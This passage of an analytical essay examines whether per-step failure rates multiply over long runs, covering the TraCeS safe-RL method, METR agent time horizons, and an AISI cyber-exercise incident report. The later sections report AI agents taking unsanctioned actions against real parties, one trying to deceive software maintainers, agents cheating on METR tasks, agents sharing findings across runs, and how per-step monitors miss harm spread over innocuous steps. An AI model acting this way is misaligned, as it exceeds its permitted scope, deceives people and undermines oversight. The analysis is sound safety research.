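The bound is extremely loose for long runs. TraCeS keeps each factor at or above e^(−7), so the score of a T-step run is only guaranteed to be at least e^(−7T). At 1,000 steps, the bound is the variance multiplied by about 10^6080. We get a much tighter bound from the fact that log E[F_T] is at most 0 and log F_T is at least −7T, so the gap at 1,000 steps cannot exceed 7,000. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is a worst case and may be loose, but the looseness does not make the policy less safe.

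Discounting is a more serious problem. For tasks without a fixed end, TraCeS gives later surrogate costs less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a surrogate cost of 7 at step 500 adds 0.046 to the total, well within the budget of 0.105. A policy could therefore cross the limit at that step in every run and still meet the discounted condition.

### How well TraCeS performed

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a true limit of 25, using a script to label the runs. The table shows average reward and average total cost on eight of the tasks. The first method had access to the true cost and the limit, RLSF had access only to the limit, and the baseline and TraCeS had access to neither.

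| Task | Cost and limit known | RLSF | Baseline | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle 1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 40.2 / 25.3 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| Point robot, circle 2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 39.9 / 2.6 | 40.2 / 22.7 | 41.1 / 19.8 |
| Car, circle 1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 18.0 / 28.2 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| Car, circle 2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 15.3 / 44.0 | 15.2 / 11.9 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 3,097 / 20.3 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
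| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,624 / 99.7 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,620 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,491 / 16.7 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

TraCeS had an average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, while the baseline exceeded 25 on seven. The largest difference was on Hopper, where TraCeS averaged 17.1 and the baseline averaged 284.2. RLSF exceeded the limit only on the car's first circle task, and had a lower cost than TraCeS on five of the eight tasks in the table. TraCeS earned less reward than the method with full knowledge on 11 of the 12 tasks.

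These averages do not show whether TraCeS met its target of keeping 90% of runs within the limit. On another task, a rolling ball, its average cost was 24.7, which could happen even if as many as 95% of runs had a cost of 26.

TraCeS used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs per task, with 50 labels in a 1,000-step run. With 1,000 labelled runs, its average cost stayed below 25 on every task, though the Walker's reward fell from 2,211 to 1,657. Performance was less reliable when each run had a single label at the end. With 5,000 such runs, the average cost was 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on a car-racing task, but 26.6 on a second ant task and 50.8 on HalfCheetah.

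Low and colleagues also changed some labels at random. They argue that noisy labels make the policy more cautious, because the scores vary more and the Jensen gap widens. But on Hopper, the average cost rose from 18.0 with no wrong labels to 33.9 with 5% wrong and 49.0 with 20% wrong. The argument assumes that the scores are correct on average, but wrong labels can bias them.

In a small study, a person watched HalfCheetah runs and labelled each one unsafe if the robot fell within 150 steps. Each method was trained three times on 100 labelled runs, and the person then judged ten new runs from each resulting policy without knowing which method had produced them. The share of safe runs was 66.7% for TraCeS, 50.0% for RLSF and 33.3% for the baseline. Each method had only 30 test runs, so TraCeS led RLSF by just five. The study did not test a limit on a running total, because a single fall made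 a run unsafe.

Low and colleagues list three limitations. The agent can break the limit while it is learning, someone or something has to provide the labels, and the standard for labeling must stay reasonably constant. If operators become stricter over time, the same prefix may receive conflicting labels, and the model may need recalibration.

### When a violation can be repaired

Suppose a borrower must repay a loan by the end of the month. She borrows on day 3 and repays on day 20. An observer might score the month so far at 0.6 after the loan and 0.95 after the repayment. The factor for the repayment is then 0.95 / 0.6 = 1.58. The product still gives the right final score, but 1.58 is greater than 1, so it is not a probability, and its surrogate cost is −0.46, which lowers the running total.

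TraCeS cannot represent this, because its network never produces a factor above 1. Suppose half the training labels mark months with an unpaid loan "unsafe", and the other half mark the same months after repayment "safe". The later score cannot be higher than the earlier one, so the best the network can do is score both 0.5. Allowing factors above 1 would help with intermediate scores, but no factor can raise a score of exactly 0. Reach-avoid problems have the same difficulty, because a run can go from failure to success when it reaches the target.

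If the rule concerns only the debt at the deadline, one remedy is to label every earlier prefix safe, since none can break the rule before then. Every earlier factor is 1, and the factor at the deadline is 0 if any debt remains and 1 otherwise. The memory must include the debt and the date. This restores monotone violation but removes the intermediate labels that help the model find the decisive step. TraCeS was less reliable without those labels.

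Methods that track the remaining budget also need care when costs can be negative. Sootla and colleagues replace one limit on the final total with a limit at every step, and the two are equivalent only because their costs are never negative. With negative costs, the running total can exceed the limit and later fall back within it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses the term "anytime constraints" for limits that must hold at every step. An anytime limit of zero debt, for example, would forbid a loan no matter how soon the borrower repaid it.

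## Long runs by AI agents: whether per-step failure rates multiply

The usual argument about long runs by AI agents leaves no budget for mistakes. An AI agent, in this sense, is a language model that works through a task on its own, choosing one action after another with tools such as a command line or a web browser. If it errs with probability ε at every step, independently of the other steps, and one error spoils the run, it finishes n steps without error with probability

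(1 − ε)^n

In a typical example from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on tests of AI agents, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes a twenty-step chain only 36% of the time. This calculation is the product ∏ φ(s_t, a_t) with the same factor, 0.95, at every step.

The best evidence on whether per-step failure rates multiply concerns task success rather than safety, because researchers have measured task success at many task lengths but have much less data on unsafe actions. Task success differs from safety because an agent can fail a task harmlessly by giving up, or complete it by doing something nobody allowed.

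Most of the measurements come from METR, a research organisation that gives agents software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times human experts on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

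### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If each step corresponds to one human minute and ε is 1%, the half-life is 69 minutes.

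Measuring length in human minutes avoids having to decide what counts as a step. The formula gives an hour of work the same chance of success whether we treat it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed. Ord took the formula's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents rarely recover from a failed one.

Ord's evidence was fairly informal. He drew constant-rate curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which need one more parameter, but he called for a proper statistical comparison. He also used the constant-rate model to predict that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

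The human experts' results did not fit a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct prediction is 0.4% and the gap is larger than he reported.

### Testing the constant rate

The predicted ratio is further off for newer models than it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Metavert took the horizons in the table from METR's data file in October 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Google makes Gemini.

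| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

All six ratios are below 0.32. METR reads both horizons off one logistic curve, which cannot match a constant failure rate exactly. If the curve were fitted to plenty of data from an agent whose failure rate really was constant, it would give a ratio of about 0.25 or more. All six ratios are below 0.25 as well.

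The individual figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable, which includes the one for Mythos Preview. The six ratios also share one set of tasks, so they are not independent tests. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer and could not rule out that they should be 50% longer. Increasing them by 50% would still leave five of the six ratios below 0.32.

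An older version of the task suite gave a less clear result. The slopes fitted to that version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) imply ratios of 0.29 for GPT-5 and 0.27 for o3, another OpenAI model.

Cheating makes the time horizons of the newest models even harder to estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

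Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a formula with one more parameter, k:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is the half-life formula, and with k below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. For every model, k was below 1, typically around 0.6, and for the human experts it was about 0.37.

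A k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, in the middle of the table's range. With this k, the simple product overestimates the chance of success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. For a task a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, the chance is 84%, but the simple product gives 93%. For a task four times as long as the horizon, the figures are 20% and 6%.

Safety requirements usually concern the far end of this curve, where failures are rare and the data provide little guidance. Ord notes that the new formula and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, but the new formula gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

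### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A falling curve of this kind can arise even if agents do not become more reliable as they work. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, with a half-life of one hour for half the tasks and 16 hours for the other half. Overall, the agent succeeds 80% of the time at about 40 minutes and 50% of the time at about three hours, so the ratio of the two times is 0.22. On the longer tasks, nearly all the successes come from the easier kind, which makes the overall failure rate appear to fall. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. A mix of relaxed and cautious judges distorts a product of approval rates in the same way.

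In METR's results, tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had been a fair coin flip, only about 3% of tasks would have given six identical results.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A constant risk of failure per human minute cannot produce the plateau between 2 and 30 minutes.

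Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to succeed at a task twice in two runs as to succeed once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. In the example with two kinds of task, two runs of a three-hour task both succeed 39% of the time, which is also the success rate for a single run at six hours. Squaring the 50% success rate for a single three-hour run would give 25%.

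Zhao applied this relation to METR's records. For five leading models on the older suite, pairs of runs succeeded together more often than constant rates would allow, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. On the newer suite, the finding depended on how METR had obtained the human times. It held for nine of ten leading models when Zhao included all tasks, but for none when Zhao kept only tasks that humans had completed while being timed. Zhao did not find a falling rate with any confidence for any model.

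The calculation assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that longer tasks have the same mix of difficulties as shorter ones. Zhao adds that a rising rate could mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time humans take. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who states that AI assistants did much of the derivation. But older, well-established mathematics supports its negative result, which is that a success curve with one run per task cannot show whether the failure rate falls within tasks or only differs between them. The low ratios in the table are therefore evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant rate.

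Testing that directly requires running the same task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, with 10,664 runs on artificial tasks of adjustable length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell geometrically with length, as (1 − ε)^n predicts, and this curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. In the other eight, accuracy held up until some critical length and then dropped. The speed of the decline varied almost as much between tasks as between models, so even where the formula works, ε depends on the task as well as the model.

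METR's suite leaves out the tasks that would best fit the product formula. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could solve them in parallel. A typical long task in the suite is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers a new problem and the agent has to remember what it has already tried.

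### Errors that an agent can correct

The formula also treats every error as final, but agents notice some of their mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper Ord was replying to, Kwa and colleagues compared transcripts of failed runs and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

If an agent corrects nine errors in ten as it goes, a 1% error rate per step becomes an effective rate of 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The per-step probabilities still multiply, with a smaller ε, but this fails when recovery depends on the run as a whole. Suppose instead that the agent corrects nothing along the way, but can check its result at the end and start again once if it is wrong. It then completes 100 steps with probability 0.60. For 200 steps the half-life rule predicts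 0.60² = 0.36, but the true figure is 0.25, because both attempts are now twice as long.

An agent can do better on long tasks than its early error rate suggests if it recovers from its errors, or if it learns during the task how its tools behave and so makes fewer errors later. Per-step factors that depend on the earlier steps could represent both this case and the opposite one, in which the error rate rises during the task.

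Correcting errors improves safety much less than it improves task success. An agent can rewrite a faulty program, but it can't withdraw a message that somebody has already read. If safety requires that no step harm anyone, the product can leave out only the errors that the agent catches before acting.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published figures on unsafe actions themselves. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainers of a piece of public software. AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters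 against cyber misuse, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such actions occur in ordinary use.

The agents took these actions to complete the task, so a more persistent agent may finish more tasks and also break more rules.

If the 19 actions had fallen on the 122 runs independently and at one common rate, the expected number of runs with at least one would be

122 × (1 − (121/122)^19) = 17.7

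The actual number was 10, and chance alone would produce a number that low less than once in a million times. Multiplying an average rate as if steps were independent therefore overstates the share of unsafe runs, giving about 14% when the actual share was 8%. Only the first unsanctioned action in each run matters for the probability that the run stays safe, as with the punctured tyre.

Pooling different models accounts for only a small part of the clustering. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run out of 35, and the other five models took none. Ten runs were affected in all, so nine were runs of Mythos 5. If its 17 actions had been independent, we would expect about 14 affected runs, and the probability of nine or fewer would be about three in ten thousand.

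The remaining 43 runs still mix different conditions. AISI used two different simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. If most of the actions came from those runs, each run could have had its own constant rate. The count also depends on how investigators divide an agent's activity into separate actions. AISI says that most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

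Predictions for longer runs depend on the cause of the clustering. Of the Mythos 5 runs, 79% had no unsanctioned action. If every step carries the same independent risk, the probability that a run ten times as long has no unsanctioned action would be 0.79^10, or about 9%. If the risk comes entirely from a faulty prompt, the probability could remain at 79%.

Runs can also depend on each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left, so the ten affected runs were not independent.

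### Judging single steps and whole runs

Steps that are each acceptable can add up to a harmful whole, as when a car keeps changing lanes. Reading about a software project, opening an account and proposing a change are all ordinary actions, so a reviewer who sees them one at a time may approve each one even if the sequence is harmful.

AISI's investigation used both kinds of judgment. The first sign was an automatic alarm about unusual data leaving one test system. Staff then reviewed all the runs, using automated transcript scans and expert reading, and found that ten were affected.

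A monitor that checks every step also makes errors that compound over a run. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and these mistakes are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 63% of harmless runs of 1,000 steps.

The monitor can also miss harm. Suppose a run contains five harmful steps and the monitor misses each with probability one half. If the misses are independent, the monitor misses all five about 3% of the time. If the misses share a cause, for instance that each step looks harmless without the others, the monitor misses either all five or none, and the run goes undetected half the time.
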